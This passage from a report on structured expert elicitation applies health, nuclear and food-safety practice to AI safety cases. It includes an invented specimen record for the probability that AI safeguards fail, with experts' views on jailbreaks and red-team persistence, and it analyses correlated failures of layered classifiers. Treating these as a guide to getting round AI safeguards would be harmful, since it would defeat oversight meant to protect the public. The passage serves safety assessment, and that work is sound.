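| Modified Delphi | Only summaries of the other answers, over several rounds | Agreement, or an average after a fixed number of rounds | Many experts have to take part |
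| Cooke's classical model | None required | An average weighted by answers to seed questions | Disagreement must remain visible, and the experts are comfortable with statistics |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private rounds | An average of the second answers | Many experts have to take part |
| MRC | None required, though discussion may follow | An average with equal weights | Time is short, or experts have to estimate many quantities |

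In SHELF, if the experts can't agree, the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would conclude after hearing the discussion. The group can then settle on a distribution without anyone having to change their mind. But the task force warns that methods aimed at consensus can hide disagreement and make the final distribution too narrow. This is a serious drawback when the purpose is to find out how much doubt remains.

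The task force advised each decision-making body to specify one protocol and use it consistently, but did not recommend a particular one. It urged anyone who does not follow an established protocol to be open about their methods and results. A single protocol would also suit an AI regulator, because developers could not then choose whichever method gave the most favourable answer for each model.

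Cost is becoming a weaker reason to use informal methods. *STEER* (Jankovic, Horscroft and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of free resources for running structured elicitations in health. The University of York hosts the resources, which include tools in Excel and R, and runs short courses. With these tools, organisers don't have to write their own software, but they still have to find suitable experts and persuade them to take part.

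### What companies submit

Nearly all companies rely on expert judgment, but few collect it in a structured way. *Trust the Experts?*, a review by van Hest, Upton and colleagues cited in the ISPOR report, covered 25 company submissions from 2018 and 2019. Experts had supplied a total of 173 model inputs in 23 of them. Only four appraisals included details of the method, such as a questionnaire or a transcript.

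More recent figures are only a little better. Forsyth examined 35 cancer appraisals from October 2023 to October 2024 and found four that had used structured elicitation for long-term survival. Greaves, Goldbacher and colleagues, in *Are We SEEing It Yet?*, found 15 appraisals from 2022 to 2025 that mentioned expert elicitation. Five had used a structured method and five an unstructured one, such as interviews. In the other five, the company had not elicited anything, and the EAG recommended that it do so because the missing evidence could greatly change the treatment's estimated value. One company said it could not find enough experts because the disease was too rare.

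*Use and Acceptability of Structured Expert Elicitation in NICE Technology Appraisals*, presented by Rupniewska, Mehboob and colleagues in November 2026, provides the largest count: 29 appraisals with structured elicitation, all but two from the previous five years. Ten did not report the number of experts, and three gave too little information to show whether the method had been structured. The committee discussed the elicitation in its guidance for only eight appraisals, and in six of those it accepted the results for at least some inputs. This is encouraging for companies, but eight cases are few. The committee could have left the elicitation out of its guidance for the other 21 because it found the numbers convincing or because they hardly affected the result.

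In appraisal TA891, the committee rejected the elicited values. It was unsure about the method and the results, and objected that the company had used the experts' figures for only one of the treatments it was comparing. That objection matters because the ICER depends on the difference between treatments. If experts overestimate survival by 10 percentage points on both treatments, much of the error cancels out, but if one figure comes from those experts and the other from data, the whole error remains in the difference. Uplift is also a difference, so a developer could make the same mistake by measuring how often novices succeed without AI but asking experts how often novices would succeed with it.

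In TA1115, the company said that a structured elicitation supported its survival curve. The committee preferred the EAG's curves, and its guidance did not discuss the elicitation further. Following a recognised procedure therefore does not guarantee that a company's numbers will be accepted, just as following the SSHAC process does not guarantee acceptance by the NRC.

### Running the judgments through the model

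A panel's combined answer is a distribution, and the model has to use all of it. Probabilistic sensitivity analysis runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from such distributions, as in SaferAI's simulation. The ICER is the average extra cost across these runs divided by the average number of QALYs gained. NICE wants the committee's preferred estimate to come from such an analysis where possible, unless the model is linear (equal changes in an input always change the result by equal amounts).

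The invented medicine shows why. Suppose the panel gives equal probability to each of the four values of s in the table. If the analyst puts their average, 55%, into the model, the ICER is about £40,000. Running the model for each value and averaging the QALYs gives 1.33 QALYs and an ICER of about £34,000, which is within NICE's range. The results differ because life expectancy rises faster as s increases, so the values above the average add more QALYs than the values below it take away.

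Half of the average gain comes from the most optimistic value. If the committee rejected 70% as implausible and gave the other three values equal probability, the ICER would rise to about £50,000. An EAG therefore has to examine the ends of an elicited distribution as closely as its middle. In an AI safety case, the most harmful values would also contribute most to the average, so a developer could considerably lower its estimate of harm by excluding them.

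NICE also asks for the probability that the medicine is cost-effective at £25,000 and at £35,000 per QALY. With all four values, these probabilities are 25% and 50%. The committee would then know that, although the average ICER is just inside the range, there is an even chance that the true figure is above £35,000.

The simulation covers only the uncertainty built into it. In the example, every run assumes that the death rate stays constant after year two. NICE asks companies to document assumptions like this and to run the model again with plausible alternatives. Companies can also give each alternative a probability, but must explain where the probabilities came from, including any expert advice. Inputs that tend to rise and fall together also need care, because drawing them separately can make the results look more certain than they are.

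### Approval while the evidence comes in

If the evidence is too uncertain for the committee to recommend a medicine outright, the committee may recommend it with managed access. Patients can then have the medicine for a limited period while the company collects more data, and a special fund pays for it at a temporary price. NICE sets three conditions. The medicine must have a plausible chance of being cost-effective at the agreed price, new evidence must be able to resolve the uncertainty, and collecting that evidence must be feasible within five years without overburdening patients and staff.

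The hypothetical medicine would be a good candidate because the main uncertainty is how many two-year survivors will be alive at year five, and the company can find out by following the trial's patients for three more years.

The company must state in advance which uncertainties the data will address, where the data will come from and how it will analyse them. NICE then assesses whether the plan is realistic. During the managed access period, a group with members from NICE, the health service and the company receives regular progress reports. For agreements longer than two years, NICE may hold a review partway through. At the end, the company must make a new submission or NICE withdraws the guidance. If the committee then decides against the medicine, new patients will not get it. The committee cannot grant a second period of managed access, so a company can't keep a medicine in use indefinitely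 by promising more data.

Managed access can also be used to test the experts. If a panel said in 2026 that 60% of the survivors would be alive at year five, the trial will show how close that forecast was, and checking several dozen such forecasts would show whether clinicians tend to be too optimistic about new medicines. The reviews by Forsyth, Greaves and Rupniewska examine how companies elicited their numbers and how committees or EAGs responded, but do not compare the numbers with later results. NICE's experience is therefore much better evidence about how to scrutinise judgments than about how accurate they are.

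An AI regulator could approve a model for a limited time on similar terms, with named uncertainties, an agreed plan for collecting data and a fixed end date. This would work for quantities that a developer can measure within months, such as how long outsiders need to get past its safeguards. It would not settle the yearly number of catastrophic attacks, which may remain unknown for decades. The regulator must also be able to reverse the approval, which is possible only while the model stays on the developer's own servers, because the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

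### Who picks the clinicians, and what stays hidden

The company normally chooses the experts whose judgments it uses to support its case. In one published elicitation that Forsyth reviewed, all the experts were investigators in the medicine's own trial. Those doctors knew the treatment well, but may have had more reason than others to believe in it. None of the four appraisals in Forsyth's review explained how the company had chosen its experts or whether it had sought a range of views. Two stated that the company had collected declarations of interests, but the public documents did not include them.

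The EAG partly remedies this by consulting its own clinical experts. If it asked them the company's exact questions, the committee could see how much the choice of panel mattered. For some medicines and all medical devices, the EAG also makes its own assessment rather than mainly reviewing a company's. This gives the company less influence over the model, although the EAG may still depend on the company for data.

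NICE lets companies keep confidential discounts and some unpublished clinical data secret, but not the methods of a study, and not clinical opinions or assumptions that have no data behind them. The judgments must therefore be public even where some of the data are not. Companies must also list each confidential item with a reason, and if they send no list, NICE treats nothing in the document as confidential. AI developers will have good reasons to hide some details, such as which dangerous requests got past a filter, but those reasons rarely apply to an expert's estimate of how often the filter will fail.

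Even so, the public often can't tell how much a judgment mattered. If publishing the ICER would reveal a secret discount, NICE may say only whether it is above or below the level that counts as good value. The committee and the EAG see the full figures, but an outside researcher who wanted to try a different survival estimate from the company's could not reproduce the result. Forsyth also found that some submissions cited supporting documents that were not public.

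Elicitation also leaves out some uncertainty. Experts estimate the inputs of a model that somebody else designed, and may have no chance to point out that it omits something important, such as a new treatment that patients will receive later. Sometimes experts also know too little to narrow down the answer. The ISPOR report gives the example of infection rates for a new virus, where experts may have seen too few cases to put their opinion into numbers. The most honest result would then be a very wide distribution, and the company would have learned little from the panel it paid for.

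Companies often leave the experts' uncertainty out of the model. Forsyth found that they used elicited survival mainly as an informal check on a curve they had fitted to the trial data. In the invented example, the company could fit a curve that gives 60%, note that this lies within its panel's range of 40% to 70%, and report an ICER of £30,000. All of this would be true, but the committee would not learn from the ICER that the panel's answers are consistent with ICERs from £17,000 to £130,000.

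## What should the record of an elicited probability contain?

A provenance record shows who gave a number, when, in answer to what question, on what evidence, and how the number changed. METR could find faults in Anthropic's survey on automated research because the company still had the questionnaire and knew what had happened to individual answers. If a developer keeps only the final figure, a reviewer can judge whether it looks plausible but can't find the source of an error.

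Lawmakers have not settled what records developers should keep. Jackson and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 largely leave the methods of risk assessment undefined, and that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. Other fields have been more specific.

### What other fields already ask for

Iglesias, Thompson and colleagues (2016) developed a checklist for health economists in *Reporting guidelines for the use of expert judgement in model-based economic evaluations*. They drew up 17 items and asked specialists which ones every published elicitation should report. Of the 50 people they invited, 17 answered the first round and 12 completed the second. They kept the 16 items that at least 75% of the panel thought necessary.

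The item that failed, with 67%, was "data recording", by which Iglesias and colleagues meant the format in which organisers note down the answers, such as pen and paper or a spreadsheet. The format matters to an auditor because anyone can overwrite a spreadsheet cell without leaving a trace, though it may be a trivial detail in a journal article. In a second checklist, for Delphi studies, an item on ethics also got 67%, but the team kept it because most journals require it anyway. The checklist records what a dozen specialists considered reasonable, and nobody has shown that studies that follow it produce better numbers.

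EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) divides the record into three documents. A short report gives the result to the people who will use it. A technical document describes the process in enough detail for a reader to repeat it with different experts. The third gives each expert confidential feedback. The guidance is still in use. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes courses that taught it to EFSA's staff and to experts from EU countries.

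The table compares these requirements with AI practice. The nuclear column follows the 2024 guide by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the health column follows the checklist by Iglesias and colleagues. No rule specifies what an AI company must record, so the AI column describes what Anthropic did in its February survey. "Established" marks items already requested in nuclear, health or food guidance, and "proposal" marks additions for AI safety cases.

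| Item | Nuclear guidance | Health guidance | Anthropic's survey | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question | The issue, assumptions and boundary conditions | A copy of the questions | A sentence in public, full wording to METR | Established |
| Claim it supports | How the result will inform the decision | How the economic model will use the result | Named in the risk report | Established, but a link to a numbered claim is a proposal |
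| Who answered | Names and backgrounds | Number of experts and selection criteria | 16 staff, by type of work | Established |
| Who declined | Not listed | Not listed | One missing answer, counted as a no | Established in food safety |
| Interests | A written statement from each expert | Not listed, though the MRC protocol asks for them | All were employees | Established |
| Evidence shown | All data considered, including data not used | Training materials | Some staff had used early versions of the model | Established, but model version and date are a proposal |
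| Individual answers | Every expert's input | Individual and combined estimates | A total in public, details to METR | Established |
| Reasons | Required for each judgment | Not listed | A summary | Established |
| Revisions | The reason for each change | Not listed | Details of follow-ups to METR | Established, but who prompted the change is a proposal |
| Combination rule | The rule and the reason for it | The type of rule and how it works | A count of yes and no answers | Established |
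| Known doubts | Possible biases and limits on use | The degree of uncertainty | A general warning that such assessments are subjective | Established |
| Expiry | How long the result should last and what would change it | Not listed | No date for the survey itself | Established as advice, but compulsory renewal is a proposal |

Most of the standard therefore exists already. An AI regulator would mainly have to combine the lists and make them compulsory.

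### The fields

The record should contain the question exactly as the experts saw it, with the answer options, definitions and any worksheet. In the valve project described earlier, the worksheet had one column for the size of a leak and another for the rate of flow. The two columns did not match, and the experts were unsure which one their failure rates referred to. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that the organisers had tested the worksheet without noticing the problem. A report that mentioned only "valve failure rates" would have hidden it.

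The safeguard failure probability b could cause similar confusion. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests. Someone who sends 100 requests, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, has a

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

chance of at least one answer. One expert could say 0.01 and another 0.63 about the same filter, because one is thinking of requests and the other of people. If the organisers change the wording at the experts' request, EFSA expects them to explain the change and what it means for the use of the result.

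The record should also identify, by number, the claim in the safety case that relies on the probability. A developer might ask a panel about novices and later cite the answer in an argument about trained chemists. A reviewer who can look up the claim can compare the two populations.

The list of people should include those who declined or left a question blank. EFSA wants organisers to document whom they contacted, so that readers can notice if, for example, a whole group of stakeholders refused. Organisers should also write down what expertise they need before they choose anyone, then compare the final panel with that description. Otherwise they can adjust the description to fit whoever agreed to take part. The written statement of interests that the NRC recommends should cover employment, shares and paid work, as well as any work for competitors or for groups that campaign against the developer,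 since interests can raise an answer as well as lower it.

The evidence field should state the date and the versions of the model and safeguards, because a developer can change a filter overnight. It should also list anything the experts asked for but did not get. A developer that later corrects a document, as Anthropic did with its April report, should tell every expert who relied on the original.

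The record should keep experts' reasons in their own words, even when the reasons are poor. In a worked example by EFSA, an invented expert explains a median with "I guess", and another leaves every reason for the median and quartiles blank. EFSA tells organisers to press for fuller explanations in the next round. If none comes, readers can still infer from the blank that the number may have little basis. The organisers should then send the compiled answers back to the experts, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises, to catch copying errors.

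For each revision, the record should include the old and new answers, the time, the reason, and who started the conversation that led to it. None of the existing guidance requires the last item, but in Anthropic's survey it showed that the company had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk.

The record should state why the organisers chose their rule for combining the experts' answers, and when, so that a reader can tell whether they chose it before they saw the answers. It should also include known doubts, including objections from the panel. EFSA asks organisers to report whether any expert disagreed with the final result, and to discuss complaints that could affect its use. The record also needs an expiry date and a list of events that would end its validity sooner. If the date passes or one of those events occurs, the developer should be obliged to ask the experts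 again.

### A specimen record for b

The following record is for b in the invented example, where the safety case succeeds if b is at most 0.1. Its entries are also invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and version | b, version 1.0, 17 September 2026 |
| Question | "Consider a person who attempts this misuse, would fail without AI and would succeed with the unprotected assistant. What is the probability that the safeguards fail to stop this person?" |
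| Event | The safeguards fail if the person gets enough help to succeed within 12 months of the first request. Someone with several accounts counts as one person. |
| Claim supported | Claim 4: the safeguards keep expected added events at or below 0.1 a year. |
| People asked | Nine invited, five answered. Two had no time, one would not sign the confidentiality agreement and one did not reply. |
| Evidence shown | Model build 12 with safeguards 3.1. Filter test of 2 September: 99% of harmful requests blocked. Red-team report of 4 September: 90 extra days of work to get past the safeguards. The panel asked for data on banned accounts and did not get them. |
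| Revisions | On 16 September the facilitator reminded all five experts of the event definition. D had counted any harmful answer as a failure and changed 0.2 to 0.1. Nobody else changed. |
| Combination rule | Arithmetic mean with equal weights, chosen on 1 September. Added events are proportional to b, and the organisers had no evidence that one expert was more reliable than another. |
| Result | 0.152 (before D's revision, 0.172) |
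| Known doubts | Nobody tested the safeguards against a widely shared jailbreak. The panel answered no seed questions, so its calibration is unknown. |
| Expiry | 17 March 2027, or at once if someone publishes a universal jailbreak or a tester gets past the safeguards in under 45 days. |

The individual answers come with a range that each expert was 90% sure contained the true share of such people who would get through.

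| Expert | Interest | First answer | Final answer | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Employee of the developer, owns shares | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.05 | "The filter blocks 99% of harmful requests, and most people give up after a few refusals." |
| B | Paid member of the red team | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.15 | "It took us 90 extra days. Few people would keep going that long." |
| C | University researcher, none declared | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.3 | "Ninety days is right for someone working alone, but people share tricks." |
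| D | Retired fraud investigator, none declared | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.25 | "About one in ten of the offenders I dealt with kept trying for months." |
| E | Employee of a rival developer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 to 0.98 | "There's an even chance that someone publishes a universal jailbreak. After that the filter stops almost nobody." |

The mean is above the limit, so the record does not support claim 4. The median is exactly 0.1, and the geometric mean is

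(0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.076,

which would pass. A developer free to choose the rule after seeing the answers could therefore have reported a success.

The reasons are at least as useful as the average. A's answer depends on people giving up after a few refusals, which the developer could check against its own logs. E expects either almost all attackers or almost none to succeed, depending on one event, rather than about half. E's very wide range hints at this. More red-teaming by people working alone would do little to resolve B and E's disagreement. The lowest answer comes from an employee and the highest from a rival's employee, which proves nothing about either person but gives an auditor good reason to question both.

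### Grading the origin of a number

Even a complete record can describe a poorly founded number. NUSAP, a notation that Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed in 1990, adds a judgment of the number's quality. The letters stand for Numeral, Unit, Spread, Assessment and Pedigree. *Towards a Synthesis* describes Assessment as an expert judgment of how reliable the number is, and Pedigree as a systematic evaluation, on several criteria, of the process that produced it.

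Analysts usually score pedigree from 0 to 4 on criteria such as how closely what they measured resembles what they want to know, how much data they have, how sound their method is, and how well they have validated the result. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, judges validation by how far analysts have been able to check a number against independent sources. The score is lower if the check is indirect, for instance because the only independent data cover a different period or a related quantity.

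For the specimen, the notation might look like this.

| Part | Entry for b |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 0.152 |
| Unit | Probability per person, over 12 months |
| Spread | Individual answers from 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Assessment | Low reliability |
| Pedigree | Resemblance 2, data 1, method 3, validation 0 |

The red team resembles real attackers to some extent, and the panel followed a sound procedure. But there is little data on how long attackers persist, and nobody has compared b with real attempts. A developer shouldn't average the four scores, because a high score for procedure would then partly offset the lack of validation. The scores are themselves opinions. PBL expects more than one expert to supply them, and recommends diagrams that show each criterion separately.

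*Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment* (Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues, 2005) reports four case studies in which NUSAP worked for complex models as well as simple calculations, and for assumptions as well as numbers. The finding about assumptions matters for AI because a developer could also grade a claim such as "the classifiers run on all traffic". In the case of Anthropic's contractor traffic, somebody giving that claim a validation score would have had to ask whether anyone had checked it. But the case studies come from environmental science, and the two people who invented NUSAP helped write the paper.

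### Linking and locking the record

A safety case may contain hundreds of numbers, so a reviewer needs a quick way to trace a headline claim back to the elicited answers behind it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a suitable format, PROV, in 2013. It describes history in terms of entities (such as a document or a number), activities (such as a workshop or a calculation) and agents (people, organisations or software). Standard links between these record, for example, that an activity used or generated an entity, or that one entity is a revision of an earlier one.

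For the specimen, a reviewer could follow these links:

1. Claim 4 relies on the estimate 0.152.
2. A calculation on 17 September generated 0.152 from five final answers.
3. D's final answer of 0.1 is a revision of D's first answer of 0.2.
4. D gave the first answer in a session that used the question and the evidence listed in the record.

The links can also be followed in the other direction. If the developer finds that the filter test of 2 September was faulty, a computer can list every answer, average and claim that depends on it. Without the links, staff would have to remember which experts had seen the test. But PROV is only a format and doesn't ensure that the record is true, so a developer could use it to write a false history with every link in place.

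Locking the protocol before the first session makes such a history harder to write afterwards. The organisers send the protocol to the regulator or another outsider, who records the time. It contains the question, the panel, the combination rule and the treatment of missing answers. For example, Iglesias and colleagues set a target of 15 experts in their dated protocol, so readers can see that the final panel of 12 fell short. The team provides that protocol on request, though, and an outside time stamp would give stronger proof that nobody had altered it.

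The organisers can lock an expert's answer without showing it to anyone else. A standard program turns the file containing the answer into a short code called a hash, and changing a single character of the file produces a different hash. The organisers give the hash to the outsider on the day the expert answers. If they later produce a file that doesn't match the hash, the file has changed. The file has to include a long random string, because otherwise somebody could discover the answer by calculating the hashes of 0.01, 0.02 and so on until one matched.

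A dishonest developer could still run three panels, lock a protocol for each and report only the most favourable result. The outsider should number the protocols, and the developer should have to account for each one, including any it abandoned. Outside time stamps and numbered protocols are proposals, whereas existing guidance calls for a written plan but mostly relies on the organisers to keep it honestly.

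### Naming experts or protecting their candour

The nuclear and food guides disagree about how to identify experts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants experts named because people who use a judgment want to know where it came from. EFSA also publishes the experts' names and affiliations, but reports their answers under neutral codes. It worries that experts might refuse to take part, or change their answers, if they thought they would have to justify those answers to a company or government.

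EFSA's worry seems especially serious for AI, because many of the people who understand these systems work for a few companies or may want to later.

But codes give less protection on a small panel. EFSA's worked example has four invented participants, including a scheduler at a transport company and a border inspector. Expert 1 justifies an upper limit by writing "I have checked our logs", which would help a colleague guess who wrote it. EFSA advises organisers not to give an expert's background if only one or a few panel members share it. In the specimen, anyone who saw the interests beside the answers could identify A and E from the list of names.

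A reasonable compromise is to give the regulator the full record, with names, and to publish the coded answers separately from the list of experts. The public version would summarise interests for the whole panel. Readers would then not know that the lowest answer came from an employee, and would have to rely on the auditor to take that into account. Experts could waive their anonymity, but the organisers should ask them before anyone answers. Otherwise, only those who gave reassuring answers might agree.

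Employees may also need protection from their own employer. For sensitive cases, EFSA recommends that outside contractors with a duty of confidentiality run the elicitation. A contractor could give the developer only the coded answers and keep the names for the regulator. Each expert should also learn their own code and receive a summary of what they said and how the organisers used it, which EFSA provides on request. With such a summary, the Anthropic employee whose missing answer was counted as a "no" could have objected.

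### Leaving out dangerous details

Some evidence is too dangerous to publish, such as a description of requests that got past a filter. An expert's reasons may also be dangerous if they explain a weakness. Jackson and colleagues call for tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts. For an elicited probability, the regulator could see the whole record, cleared reviewers could see the evidence relevant to their work, and the public could see the question, the numbers and edited reasons.

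The numbers themselves are rarely dangerous to publish. Knowing that an expert puts b at 0.5 does not help anyone get past the safeguards. Where the developer removes text, it should leave a visible gap with a short neutral description, such as "E describes an untested method of attack". Deleting the reason without marking the gap would make E's answer look arbitrary and easier to dismiss. The developer can also publish a hash of the full text, so that a reviewer who later gets access can confirm it is the original.

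The event definition is harder to edit for publication, because a precise description of the harm may reveal how to cause it. The public version could use a code name for the pathway but still include the time period, the type of attacker and what counts as success. Outsiders need those details to compare the probability with other estimates.

### Estimates made by language models

None of the nuclear, health or food guidance in the table covers language models as experts, so this part of the standard is a proposal. The record should give the exact model version, the full instructions, the settings, any documents or search tools the model could use, and the output of every run, including runs the developer discarded. The outputs matter because nobody can repeat the elicitation if the provider withdraws the model.

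If the organisers reword a question and run it again, the record should contain both wordings and both sets of answers. Lorenz and Fritz disclosed that they had reworded and rerun the question about ransoms after their simulated experts misread it. A developer that recorded only the last run could keep rewording the question until it got the answer it wanted. With a model in place of a human panel, no one would object to the repeated questioning.

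The record should list models' answers separately from people's. Fifty runs of one model should count as one source, because the runs share most of their errors. Under "interests", the record should state who made the model and whether that model is related to the system under assessment.

Experts may also consult a language model before answering. If all five members of the panel ask the same model about b, their answers will be less independent than they look. The organisers should ask each expert whether they consulted a model and keep the relevant exchanges. A ban might be simpler, but it would be hard to enforce when experts answer from home.

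### Keeping up with frequent releases

EFSA estimates that one round of a Delphi survey takes about five to ten weeks, including two to four weeks for the experts to reply. A developer that releases a model every few weeks could not finish two rounds before the next release.

Much of that time goes into preparing questions, testing them and waiting for replies. Keeping the record adds little, because the question, the date, the answers and the reasons already exist once somebody has replied. Even a quick survey of staff can therefore meet the basic standard. A developer may not have had time to run a workshop, but that doesn't justify losing the questionnaire it did use.

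For risk models with many inputs, EFSA recommends starting with a "minimal assessment", a quick estimate of the uncertainty in every input. Analysts then run a sensitivity analysis and hold full elicitations only for the most influential inputs. An AI developer could do the same and spend most of its effort on b and any other number that might change the decision. If a low estimate could contribute to a catastrophe, the developer should have to hold a full elicitation even if this delays the release.

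A developer doesn't always need to start a new record for a new model. Suppose it releases build 13 with the same safeguards. It can keep the question, panel and combination rule, and put the new test results in the evidence field. The five experts answer again before they see their old answers, so that they don't just repeat them. This might take an afternoon. The new version of the record should mark which entries are new and which are carried over.

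Small updates can add up to a large change without any one of them looking alarming. If each of ten releases raised b by 10%, b would become about 2.6 times as large, enough to take it from 0.04 to just over the limit of 0.1. The developer should therefore compare each release with the last version that a full panel assessed, rather than with the release before it.

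## Which sensitivity analyses show whether a judgment decides the case?

The five experts in the specimen record put b, the chance that the safeguards fail, at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. Their average of 0.152 is above the limit of 0.1, and a regulator would want to know how easily that result could change. Analysts test this with sensitivity analysis, changing an input or assumption to see how much the conclusion changes. The exact value of a judgment hardly matters if no reasonable change to it reverses the conclusion, but the developer needs better evidence for it if a small change does.

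### Break-even values

A break-even value is the value of an input at which the decision would change. The expected number of added events a year is 20 × 0.05 × b = b, so the break-even value of b is 0.1 and the case fails above it. The experts only have to agree on which side of 0.1 b lies. A's estimate of 0.01 would have to be too low by a factor of ten before the case failed, and B's by a factor of two. C's and D's estimates leave no margin.

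The break-even value of b depends on the other inputs. If N people a year attempt the misuse, the case fails when

N × 0.05 × b > 0.1, or N × b > 2.

The maximum acceptable value of b is 0.05 with 40 attempts a year and 0.2 with 10. A developer that reports only "b must stay below 0.1" leaves out a second judgment that this limit depends on, the number of attempts.

Working backwards like this can also show that a requirement is unrealistic, such as the 99.3% confidence needed in each part of the seven-day argument. But it doesn't show how likely the input is to cross the threshold, so the developer still needs the experts' ranges.

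### Averaging rules and single experts

In the specimen record, the case fails under the arithmetic mean of the five answers (0.152) but passes under their geometric mean (0.076). The next check is to leave out one expert at a time. Without E, for example, the arithmetic mean is 0.26 / 4 = 0.065.

| Answers included | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.152, fails | 0.076, passes |
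| Without A (0.01) | 0.188, fails | 0.126, fails |
| Without B (0.05) | 0.178, fails | 0.084, passes |
| Without C or D (0.1) | 0.165, fails | 0.071, passes |
| Without E (0.5) | 0.065, passes | 0.047, passes |

Removing E is the only removal that reverses the arithmetic result, and removing A is the only one that reverses the geometric result. A works for the developer and E works for a rival, so people who disagree about which averaging rule to use are partly disagreeing about whether to believe A or E.

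E's answer doesn't have to be as high as 0.5 to matter. The other four add up to 0.26, so the arithmetic mean is above 0.1 whenever E says more than 0.24. Alternatively, the analyst could keep E's answer and reduce its weight, w. The case then fails when

0.5w + 0.065 × (1 − w) > 0.1,

which means when w is above about 0.08. A regulator who sees even one chance in twelve that E is right should therefore reject the case. None of this is a reason to drop E. It tells the auditor whose reasons to read first, and E's reason was that someone might publish a universal jailbreak.

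The arithmetic mean is defensible when each expert is equally likely to be right. It then equals the expected number of events, because events are proportional to b. But one pessimist can outweigh everyone else. On a panel of five, a single answer above 0.5 makes the case fail even if the other four experts answer zero.

The geometric mean suits independent experts whose answers are as likely to be double the truth as half of it, so that an extreme answer is probably a large error. But E's answer is high because it includes an event that most of the others left out, not because of a random error in reading the same evidence. A single optimist can also sharply lower the geometric mean. If A had said 0.001, the geometric mean would have fallen to 0.048, while the arithmetic mean would have stayed at 0.150. An answer of zero would have made the geometric mean zero.

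The geometric mean also depends on how the organisers phrase the question. If they had asked for the probability that the safeguards succeed, the same experts would have said 0.99, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The geometric mean of those answers is 0.824, which implies that b is 0.176, and the case fails. Analysts can avoid the inconsistency by taking the geometric mean of the odds, p / (1 − p), which gives a b of 0.084 for either question.

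The median is 0.1 and just passes. It limits the effect of an extreme answer, but it would be the same whether E had said 0.11 or 1.

For a limit on expected harm, the arithmetic mean is the better default because it matches the quantity being limited. A developer could still plausibly defend any of these rules after seeing the answers. By choosing between the two means and dropping one expert, it could report anything from 0.047 to 0.188. NUREG-1829's pipe-break frequencies also depended heavily on the averaging rule. Fixing the rule in advance prevents anyone from choosing it for its result, though it doesn't make the rule correct.

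### Safeguards that fail together

So far b has been a single judgment. A developer might instead calculate it from the failure probabilities of two layers of protection, such as a model trained to refuse harmful requests and a classifier that checks its answers. Suppose each layer has a 0.3 probability of failing to stop an attacker. If the layers fail independently, both fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the case passes.

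Engineers have long distrusted this multiplication because of common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components that should back each other up. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which applies the idea to software in nuclear plants, distinguishes the cause from the coupling factor that lets it affect several components. If the same crew services two pumps with the wrong oil, the oil is the cause and the shared maintenance is the coupling factor. The NRC looks for coupling among components with a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment.

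The usual way to allow for this is Fleming's beta factor, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes as still the default in industrial safety standards. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. If each layer fails with probability q, the probability that both fail is about

βq + ((1 − β)q)².

If a fifth of failures share a cause, this is

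0.2 × 0.3 + (0.8 × 0.3)² = 0.06 + 0.24 × 0.24 ≈ 0.118,

and the case fails. The formula is an approximation for small probabilities. An exact calculation, with the shared cause independent of the other failures, gives 0.121.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Probability that both layers fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | Passes |
| 1% | 0.091 | Passes |
| 5% | 0.096 | Passes |
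| 10% | 0.103 | Fails |
| 20% | 0.118 | Fails |
| 50% | 0.173 | Fails |

The break-even value of β is about 7.9%. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives 1% to 10% as typical of well-designed redundant equipment and higher values for components that share their environment, design or maintenance. So the case could fail even if the two layers were as well separated as good industrial equipment. A developer that simply multiplies 0.3 by 0.3 has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that β is zero.

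Adding layers helps less than it would if they failed independently. With β at 20%, a third layer reduces the probability of total failure to 0.06 + 0.24³ ≈ 0.074, and further layers can't bring it below 0.06. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but still 0.1 if they always fail together. Even with a β of 1%, it is about 0.001, ten million times the independent figure.

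### Why AI safeguards may share a cause

A developer may build a classifier from the same base model as the assistant it monitors, or train both on the same examples of harmful requests. An attacker who finds a wording missing from the training examples may then get past both.

Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company tended to agree more, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A classifier bought from a competitor may therefore be less independent than a developer expects. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude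 and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

For safeguards, whether two models fail on the same input matters more than whether they give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) has more direct evidence of such shared failures. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, so all 15 were wrong on the other 1.6%. If each model had been wrong half the time and their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on only 0.003% of questions. A majority vote of the 15 was also less accurate (84.3%) than the best single model (90.5%), so a developer that lets several classifiers vote may do worse than if it used the best one alone. These figures come from legal questions rather than attacks on a filter, so none of them can serve as β.

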